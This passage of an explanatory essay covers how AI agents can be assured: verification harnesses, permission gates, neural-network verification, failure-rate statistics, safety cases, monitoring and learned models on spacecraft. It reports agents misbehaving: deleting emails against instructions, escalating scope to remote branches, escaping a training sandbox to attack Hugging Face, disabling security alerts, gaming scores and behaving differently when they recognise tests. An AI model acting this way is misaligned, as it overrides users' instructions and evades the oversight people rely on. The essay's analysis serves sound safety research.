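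Lim and colleagues propose a *verification harness* instead. The statement to prove is still that the program never reaches an error, but it covers far more behaviour. The harness treats its input as a list of instructions to open, read or close, in any order and any number, and skips any instruction that would break the library's rules, such as reading before opening. Every input then corresponds to a legitimate use of the library, so a proof for all inputs would cover every program that follows the rules. In K, S ⊢ R, those rules belong to K because they are assumptions about how the outside world will use the library. If they are too loose, the harness crashes the library by misusing it. If they are too strict, the proof misses bugs that legitimate users will encounter.

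Language-model agents drafted the harnesses from each library's code and documentation, and used temporal logic to write the rules about call order. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand and released harnesses for 29 libraries. On average, these harnesses call 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. These percentages don't measure how many of the possible call orders the harnesses cover. The researchers left out OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and one other library because each has more than 2,000 functions, which would make a harness too long to review properly.

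Nobody has yet proved the new statements, and Lim and colleagues offer them as a challenge to other researchers. The proofs will be harder because the statements must hold after any number of calls. In the example, the prover would have to come up with the condition that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, which the bug violates. Ordinary testing with the harnesses has already found new bugs in the libraries.

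The published example also shows how hard it is to cover every legitimate use. Lim and colleagues write that a program may have several streams open at once and may request up to the full 64 bytes of its buffer. Their illustrative harness, which is about 50 lines long, keeps only one stream open and never requests more than 63 bytes. A proof about this harness would therefore leave out some uses that their text permits.

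OSS-Verify's designers also had to guard against agents that meet a requirement literally but defeat its purpose. An agent that finds a real bug is allowed to repair the library and prove the statement for the new version. But a program that does nothing never crashes, so an agent could succeed by removing the library's functionality. The designers therefore penalised changes, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged every change for audit. Lim and colleagues don't report how often agents tried this shortcut, so these measures are evidence of the designers' concerns rather than of agents' behaviour. The inbox task has the same weakness if its only requirement is that no clutter remains, because an agent can satisfy that by deleting everything.

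### Whether a few prohibitions would be enough

People more hopeful about agents can reply that safety never required a full specification. Developers can forbid an agent to lose mail without defining a tidy inbox, and EO-1's team also worked from a list of harmful states. An agent could obey every prohibition by doing nothing, but usefulness is a separate matter from safety. The dispute over the verifier tax was about usefulness, specifically how much work gets done within the rules.

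Huang and colleagues' results partly support the reply, since agents kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instructions stated them. That rate is high but gives only weak assurance, because an agent that handled 100 such tasks a day would still break a constraint about once a day. Those constraints were also specific to each task, whereas the reply depends on general rules that somebody can write once.

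Even a general rule like "Do not delete data without permission" requires someone to decide what each term covers. Overwriting a file has the same effect as deleting it. One task in Ji and colleagues' test is to shorten the time that a system keeps its logs. An agent that changes this setting deletes nothing itself, but the system deletes the logs later. "Data" is too broad, because coding agents constantly create and remove temporary files, and an agent that needed permission each time would ask the user too many questions. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission requests they see, so users may not be reading them closely.

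The word "permission" causes the most trouble. Anthropic describes a case from its incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent turned to the remote branches, which are on a shared server, and Anthropic classes this as "scope escalation". The user had given permission to remove some branches, but the rule does not settle whether that included the remote copies.

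Claude Code has a setting called auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, approves them in place of the user. Its release notes show how the rule grows in practice. One set of notes from Anthropic lists three additions:

- Auto mode blocks four commands that discard work on the user's machine, unless the user asked to discard it.
- It blocks changes to a saved commit (a recorded set of code changes), unless the agent made that commit in the same session.
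- It blocks commands that tear down cloud infrastructure, unless the user asked for that specific group of resources.

Another release from Anthropic makes auto mode ask before deleting a whole folder if it cannot tell from the context which folder the command refers to. Each addition covers a case that the one-line rule left open. Two of the four additions, on discarding work and tearing down cloud infrastructure, also depend on what the user asked for, so the classifier still has to interpret the request. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* quotes the company's warning that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

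Even an unambiguous prohibition can fail if only the model enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her real inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Goldman (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks in a smaller test inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to the loss of her instruction during compaction, in which the agent's software condenses earlier text to make room for more. A program could easily have checked Yue's rule, since any deletion before her approval would have broken it, but the rule existed only as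 text in the model's input.

A gate like the invoice agent's would have protected her, and it does not need a definition of permission. The mail server could deny the agent the right to delete and let it only move messages to a holding folder, which keeps them for 30 days and which only the owner can empty. The requirement would then be that the owner can restore any message for 30 days after the agent moves it. If the server enforces these rights and the agent has no other route to the mailbox, the requirement holds even when the agent misreads the request or loses its instructions halfway through.

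The gate has drawbacks. An invoice that the agent misfiles may go unnoticed until day 31, and a company that must erase a customer's records on request needs some other way to erase them. But the prohibition can now be checked, because the harm it concerns is visible in the tool call. Limits on payments and rules about which addresses an agent may write to can be checked for the same reason.

Many other prohibitions have no checkable version. "Do not mislead a customer" and "do not reveal anything confidential" depend on what a message means, and a harmful message can go through the same tool to the same address as a harmless one. Labels like CaMeL's can track text from a confidential file, but they cannot show whether a sentence would give a customer a false belief. An oracle for that would have to judge what the customer will think, and the only candidates are a person or another language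 model.

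## Whether proof or testing can bound a learned model's behaviour

A gate can enforce a limit on payments because it only has to read the tool call. For requirements that no gate can check, such as not misleading a customer, users depend on the model's behaviour. The third point of disagreement is whether developers can show before release that a model will never break such a requirement, or will break it only very rarely. They can try to prove this for every possible input, or run the model many times and count the failures.

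### What a proof about a network covers

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a rule to the total. A common rule, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output, or to find an input that does not.

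A tiny invented network has one input x between 0 and 1, two units and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5. Verifiers usually start with a quick estimate. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1, which is true but too loose to settle the matter. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to whether the second unit is at zero:

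- If x is at most 0.5, the second unit gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is above 0.5, the second unit gives 2x − 1, so y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is below 0.5.

The requirement holds in both cases. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

Researchers have long tested verification methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. The inputs are physical quantities that describe the state of the aircraft, so a region of the input space can cover a whole class of encounters. The Remote Agent's testers had much the same advantage when they listed their parameters.

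### Why exact checking is hard

Each unit outputs either zero or a positive number, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rule out most of these without examining them, but no known method always avoids an exponential search. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input that breaks a requirement is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed violation is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

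A logical puzzle called 3-SAT shows why. It asks whether someone can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause holds, where a typical clause is "A or not-B or C". A ReLU network can encode the puzzle:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Add a unit for each clause that gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "A or not-B or C" this is ReLU(B − A − C), which is 1 only when B is true and the other two are false.
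3. Add a copy of the tiny network above for each variable. Its output is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so it rules out half-true values.
4. Ask the verifier whether any input makes all of these outputs zero. One exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Like the results on undecidability, this result concerns the worst case, and practical tools have improved greatly. Verifying the ACAS Xu properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The latest competition between verifiers allowed less than two minutes for each property.

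### The networks in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools on networks of widely varying size. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
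|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one and all 150,528 pixel values slightly does not change the label |

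Language models are also transformers, but much larger. GPT-OSS-20B, the fairly small model in the verifier tax study, has about 145 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and more than 250,000 times as many as the small vision transformers. Those vision transformers had also been made easier to verify by cutting them to two or three layers and replacing a standard component, and they label only about 60% of images correctly.

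Designing a network for verification helps, but it involves a trade-off. Another benchmark used six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the winning tool still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. The most accurate classifier labelled about 85% of images correctly, but the tool could prove that the label was both correct and stable for only 60%.

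Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers take the input most like an agent's. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate paraphrases of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The proof does not cover the model that produces the numbers, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

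Faster verifiers would not solve the problem of adversaries either, because a verifier that could check every possible email would probably find one that makes the model misuse its tools.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or omitted a required counterexample, though the winner did so only once. The runner-up, which its developers wrote mostly with a Claude model over two months, has no such error listed. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

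One alternative is to leave the network out of the proof. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) consider an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a network's estimates of its position from camera images. They model the controller and the aircraft's motion, and an algorithm computes which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. They consider it infeasible to prove that the network produces only those sequences, so a monitor checks its estimates during operation. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it may also reject harmless sequences.

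The invoice agent's gate divides the work in a similar way. With either design, developers have to run the model to find out how often it will go wrong.

### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose that an agent fails each task with the same unknown probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

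(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By this rule, Perseverance's 656 sols without a forced return gave an upper limit of about one forced return in 220 sols. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, and supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 runs.

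Running this many tests is feasible for software agents. If a run takes ten minutes and 1,000 run at once, 30,000 runs take five hours. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests covered more than four times that many. Judging the results may take more work than producing them, because many tasks have no oracle. A failure rate of one in 10,000 may also be too high. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would have about 100 failures a day, and showing that it averages no more than one would take about three million clean runs.

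### The limit that conventional software met

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With ten thousand computers running in parallel, it would take about 34 years.

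Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that two versions fail independently to that degree takes as much testing as testing the combined system directly. The objection is stronger when a language model checks another copy of itself.

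Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, and testers had no earlier reason to favour one failure rate over another, it has only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. Combining testing with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the record of similar products, raised the reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but not nearly enough for the most critical uses.

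Leahy and colleagues make the same point about self-driving vehicles. Gathering statistics to show that they meet a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways means putting unverified vehicles on the road for a long time. Under the 3/n rule, it would take three million hours without an accident, or about four months of continuous driving by 1,000 vehicles.

Spacecraft planners did not have statistical proof of extreme reliability either. The case for flying the Remote Agent rested on its domain model and its safe idle state, not on a measured failure rate. Requiring such proof would therefore rule out much conventional software too. But engineers could learn about conventional software by reading the code and reasoning about its parts, whereas evidence about a language model comes mostly from running it.

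### Where the bound stops applying

Using clean test runs to bound an agent's failure rate assumes that the runs are a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and that the agent fails 5% of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 2,000, even if 30,000 clean runs suggested a rate below one in 10,000. Repeating a small set of tasks does not solve this, because 30,000 runs of 25 scenarios test those scenarios thoroughly but give only 25 samples of what users might ask. If the agent succeeds at all 25, the 95% upper limit on the share of other scenarios it would fail is still 11%.

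The rule also assumes that the model stays the same. Strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero whenever the model or the surrounding program changes. Changes to the surrounding program affected behaviour in Ji and colleagues' test. Developers can argue that a new version is similar to the last, but that claim needs its own evidence because nobody specified the learned system.

Finally, the model has to behave in tests as it does in use. A thermostat cannot recognise an inspection, but many language models can.

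### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. It measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

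These figures measure what a model can do when someone asks. They don't show that it thinks about tests unprompted or acts differently when it does. The measurement is also fragile, since changing the wording of the questions could lower a score by up to eight points, and 11% of the variation in the ratings of real sessions depended on which model produced them.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding sessions. The models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

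The models' success depended most on the purpose they attributed to the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they identified the purpose correctly. When they identified it as measuring resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the tests match real cases only approximately.

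In other results, by contrast, models behave better when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which models control a robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. In one episode, however, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, then poured the liquid anyway.

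*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that placed Anthropic's models in an environment with an easy way to cheat, and sometimes added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and these figures come from one environment and one sentence. If the result holds, a developer who had shown that telling version 5.1 it was being tested barely changed its behaviour would have been wrong to assume the same of 5.2.

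Studies of less capable models have found weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of awareness inside its models. Anthropic reported that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

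Under the 3/n rule, thirty thousand runs without a failure bound the failure rate in situations that the model takes for tests. If the model may behave better or worse elsewhere by an unknown amount, the runs put no bound on its failure rate in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

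Developers can respond by building tests from real sessions, although OpenAI found that small inconsistencies in simulated tool responses may still let the model recognise the test. They can also adjust the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and it worked on a model whose hidden behaviour the researchers had trained into it.

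### Failure rates measured so far

Published failure rates are still so high that the 3/n rule is seldom the main obstacle. The security company Gray Swan tracks how often models game their scores instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. Gray Swan also measured how often attacks hidden in requests succeeded, and those rates ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a model from Nvidia, which had worked with Gray Swan on some of the new tests.

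These tests deliberately tempt or attack the model, so it probably fails less often in ordinary use. But even the best score, 0.8%, is 80 times one in 10,000. An agent that failed independently in 0.8% of its tasks would have only a 45% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Gray Swan's score-gaming test had 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% could mean that a model occasionally misbehaves in all of them, or that it misbehaves in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. The second pattern is easier to fix if developers find the scenario, but worse for anyone whose work resembles it. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated at an overall rate of about 10%, but two environments accounted for most of that, and in most environments it cheated in almost no runs.

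### Assurance without a closed world

Some developers and researchers accept these limits and still think they can justify releasing agents. They would give up trying to prove the model safe in advance and instead limit what each version can reach, watch it closely, widen its use in steps, and write down their whole argument for release so that others can challenge it.

The written argument is a safety case, like the one Feather and his colleagues wrote for a CubeSat's planner. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and think they could serve both AI companies and regulators. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It proposed a clear, checkable argument instead, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

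A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that fraud through the agent costs the company no more than £5,000 a day. The proof about the gate supports this claim if nobody has tampered with the register of suppliers. A weekly audit of the register provides evidence that nobody has, and a record of audits catching planted errors provides evidence that the audit works. No single piece of evidence has to cover everything, and a reader can find the weakest one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such cases as structured, defensible arguments about a system in a given context, and calls the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent".

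OpenAI made a detailed proposal after the Hugging Face attack. Its post of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The documentation would cover the training itself, the sandbox and live monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a fuller account of how the process would work:

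- A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
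- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The last rule covers assumptions that become false later, which the proof about the invented spacecraft could not do. It requires a company that learns of such an assumption to stop relying on it, but this works only if someone notices the problem. In July, OpenAI's containment had been failing for days before anyone linked its agents to Hugging Face.

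The proposal also says developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment, so they are not yet a safety case for an agent that reads someone's email. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

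A safety case depends on the judgement of whoever accepts it, and at OpenAI the company's own executives hold the veto. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviews Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 and writes that marginal decisions about risk thresholds remain "a function of vibes". Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, without saying what result would have changed the answer. thezvi adds that most of these decisions are good. EO-1 had a more definite requirement, a simulated year without an identified failure.

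### Learning from real use

Staged release has also been used in spaceflight, where EO-1's team introduced its software in orbit over ten months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by the company's own employees and release to others, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this approach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, in August, the company kept its largest training run on hold while it tried its safeguards on smaller runs.

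The statistical case for releasing a model in stages is good, because tasks from real users are a sample of real use and the model has less reason to suspect a test. But failures also have real consequences. After n tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n. If the developer then allows 10n more tasks, up to 30 may fail, however large n is, compared with three if it allows only n more. Small steps therefore keep the number of failures low, which is enough if each one is a misfiled email, but not if even one would be intolerable.

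Monitoring is meant to catch a failure before it does serious damage. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When a model reached the internet during training in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence of how well the system works, because OpenAI had built it with the July attack in mind.

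Thirty minutes is quick for an attack that takes days, but an email leaves in a second and a payment may clear within a minute. Alerts therefore suit harm that builds up slowly, while fast harm needs a check before the action, like the gate.

Staged release and monitoring also change what developers are claiming, because neither provides assurance before deployment. Staged release builds confidence during deployment, and monitoring is a form of live supervision. Developers can use both for an agent on a company's servers but could not for a planner on Mars, so agents may need less up-front assurance than spacecraft. The agents still need a way to stop when the monitor raises an alarm.

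### Stopping halfway

Pausing a training run is similar to putting a spacecraft in safe mode, because the developers can save the model and resume later, and usually nobody outside is waiting for the result. Agents at work are harder to stop. Leahy and colleagues note that engineers have done less work on specifying reasonable behaviour for when the desired behaviour is impossible.

Suppose an agent has to change three calendar entries and send three emails to move Thursday's meetings and tell everyone. If a monitor stops it after two changes and one email, one person knows the new time, another sees an unexplained change, and the third will turn up at the old time. A spacecraft in safe mode can wait for days, but the problems from a half-finished reschedule get worse until Thursday.

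Developers can reduce the problem by putting the steps that nobody can undo last:

1. The agent prepares the new times and saves the three emails as drafts.
2. A program or a person checks them.
3. The surrounding program records the old times and changes the calendar.
4. It sends the emails.

If the program stops during the first two steps, nobody else sees any change. If it stops during the third, it can restore the old times. Only a stop during the fourth leaves emails that it can't take back, and the designers can decide in advance whether the program should then send the remaining emails or a correction. With a fixed plan like CaMeL's, a checker could confirm that the program has a way to clean up at every point where it might stop. An ordinary agent decides its steps as it goes, so nobody can list the stopping points beforehand.

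The agent also must not be able to switch off the mechanism that stops it. Infobae describes a case inside OpenAI where a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts. The relay on the invented spacecraft avoided this weakness because it responded to the voltage, regardless of what the software commanded.

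Some tasks have no good stopping point, such as moving a company's customer records to a new system while orders are coming in. The company can create a stopping point by keeping the old system running, and sending it every new order, until somebody has checked the new system. The company then pays for two systems for a while, much as a spacecraft carries a larger power supply than its plans require.

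## Learned models inside spacecraft verification

Spacecraft teams have also begun to use learned models, and their engineers, like other developers, cannot check a model by reading its weights. If assurance comes from the closed world around the model, they should be able to use an unverified model safely by checking its outputs. JPL tried this on Mars in December 2025, and satellites in Earth orbit have carried learned models with varying amounts of control.

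### Two drives on Mars

Nobody can steer a Mars rover live, so human drivers study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. A bad route can strand a rover permanently. In 2009, Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

For Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December, JPL's engineers gave the route planning to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can also interpret images. According to JPL, Claude worked from high-resolution pictures taken by HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and from slopes calculated from maps of the ground's height. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first had to supply data and experience from years of driving rovers. The work then went roughly as follows:

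1. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples in the orbital pictures.
2. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints.
3. It criticised its own route and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the drive as commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from an earlier Mars mission.
5. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", the software replica of the rover that they use every day. They checked over 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings by which a rover reports its own state, to predict its positions and any hazards on the way.
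6. The rover's drivers reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, which took about two and a half hours.

Anthropic describes one of the drivers' changes. Ground-level images that Claude had not received gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers split the route there into shorter segments than Claude had. The drivers evidently had more imagery in this case, although JPL writes that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners.

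Claude's waypoints also left the exact path open. Between them, the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, mapped the ground ahead and chose a path. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* draws the options as black lines spreading out in front of the rover. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that there are about 1,700 of them before each manoeuvre. It also reports that in 2023 the rover travelled 759 metres to cross a 520-metre boulder field, avoiding rocks that were missing from the orbital pictures. Perseverance's onboard planner decides when activities happen, not where the rover goes. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) credits it with reducing wasted time and energy.

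AutoNav therefore protected the rover from rocks that Claude could not have seen. It gives less protection against sand because it assesses the shape of the ground. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that shape alone does not reveal where wheels will slip. The one change from the drivers' review that Anthropic describes concerned sand, where AutoNav was weakest.

### What the engineers checked

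The engineers checked Claude's two plans but did not verify the model. They did not need to, because the existing procedure never depended on the planner being reliable. JPL already used a daily simulation to catch mistakes by human drivers, who cannot be verified either, and Claude's plans went through the same simulation. Claude's randomness did not matter because the commands that ran were the ones the engineers had simulated and reviewed.

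All four conditions from the first section held, at least approximately. The commands were in a language that the rover's software could interpret, the simulator modelled the rover and its surroundings, engineers knew which hazards to look for, and they had one finished plan to examine. Claude's inputs were closed as well. The pictures came from NASA's orbiter and the driving notes from JPL, so no outsider could insert instructions.

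Two successful drives are very weak evidence of Claude's reliability. By the calculation in the previous section, they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78%. The case for sending the plans rested on the checks, and the drives are weak evidence about those too. To learn how well the checks work, JPL would have to count the unsafe routes that Claude proposed and the share that the simulator and the drivers caught. Neither JPL nor Anthropic gives these figures. The half-million variables don't replace them, because the variables describe one simulated drive in detail, and a simulator cannot predict a collision with a boulder missing from its map.

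Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude this way will halve planning time, but it doesn't report a measurement. In August 2026, Clubic still named only the two December drives as planned by AI.

### A network that points a satellite

Unlike Claude, which finished its plan before the rover moved, a controller that keeps reacting to its surroundings has no finished plan to review. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe how to test such a controller when it is a neural network. They start from a "trust gap", in which engineers have not tested these systems enough to trust them and do not trust them enough to test them in flight. They consider formal verification of neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control, so they rely on testing before flight and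 on separate programs that monitor the network during flight.

They object to a common test in which engineers feed recorded data to the software. This test shows whether the software runs on the flight computer, but the data doesn't change in response to the software's commands. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each command and returns the satellite's new state, so a bad decision affects what follows.

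Their example is a network they trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. It decided where a CubeSat should point, and the control system turned the satellite.

| Stage | What is real | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing; textbook physics | Thousands of tests, including searches for failures |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing; a model of the actual satellite | Further runs to gain confidence |
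| Processor in the loop | The spacecraft's processor | Ten tests |
| Hardware in the loop | The processor and a twin of the satellite's attitude control board | Eight tests |
| Robotic emulation | Physical models that move like satellites | Skipped, mainly because the network did no sensing of its own |
| Flight | Everything | A test in low Earth orbit |

The ten processor tests exposed two faults. The software calculated the pointing commands incorrectly, and the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. A recording could not have revealed the second fault.

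The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. These requirements can conflict. If the Sun is s degrees from the target, a sensor within 30 degrees of the target can be at most s + 30 degrees from the Sun. Meeting both requirements therefore requires s + 30 ≥ 45, so s must be at least 15. When the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no controller can meet both, and someone has to decide which takes priority.

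In orbit, the network prioritized avoiding the Sun over pointing at the target. It kept the Sun outside the forbidden zone throughout the test, but about 1,250 seconds in, the sensor drifted more than 30 degrees from the target. The satellite's attitude was typically within five degrees of what the simulators calculated, with the largest differences after big turns.

Hobbs and colleagues' conclusion that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit goes a little beyond their evidence. They made the comparison after the flight, starting the simulators from the satellite's actual initial state, because nobody can know that state precisely days or weeks ahead. The result supports the simulators' physics but gives less assurance about initial states that nobody simulated. An earlier German experiment, *LeLaR* (2025), also flew an attitude controller trained by reinforcement learning.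 Its developers report discrepancies between simulation and the real satellite, although the controller performed robustly in repeated manoeuvres.

### Watchdogs and guardrails

The framework adds two kinds of runtime check. A watchdog estimates whether the network is about to perform badly. The team fitted one to simulation data, linking activity inside the network to whether the network went on to meet both requirements. On the flight data, the watchdog's estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor left its permitted range. The watchdog also measures how far a situation lies from the simulations used to fit it. That measure stayed low, so the flight did not show how the watchdog performs in unfamiliar situations.

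A guardrail sits between the network and the satellite and intervenes when a command would break a safety rule. It can work in either of two ways:

- A switching guardrail hands control to a backup, which might put the satellite into safe mode.
- A filtering guardrail replaces the command with the closest one that obeys the rules. If the network asked to point the sensor 40 degrees from the Sun, the filter might make it 45.

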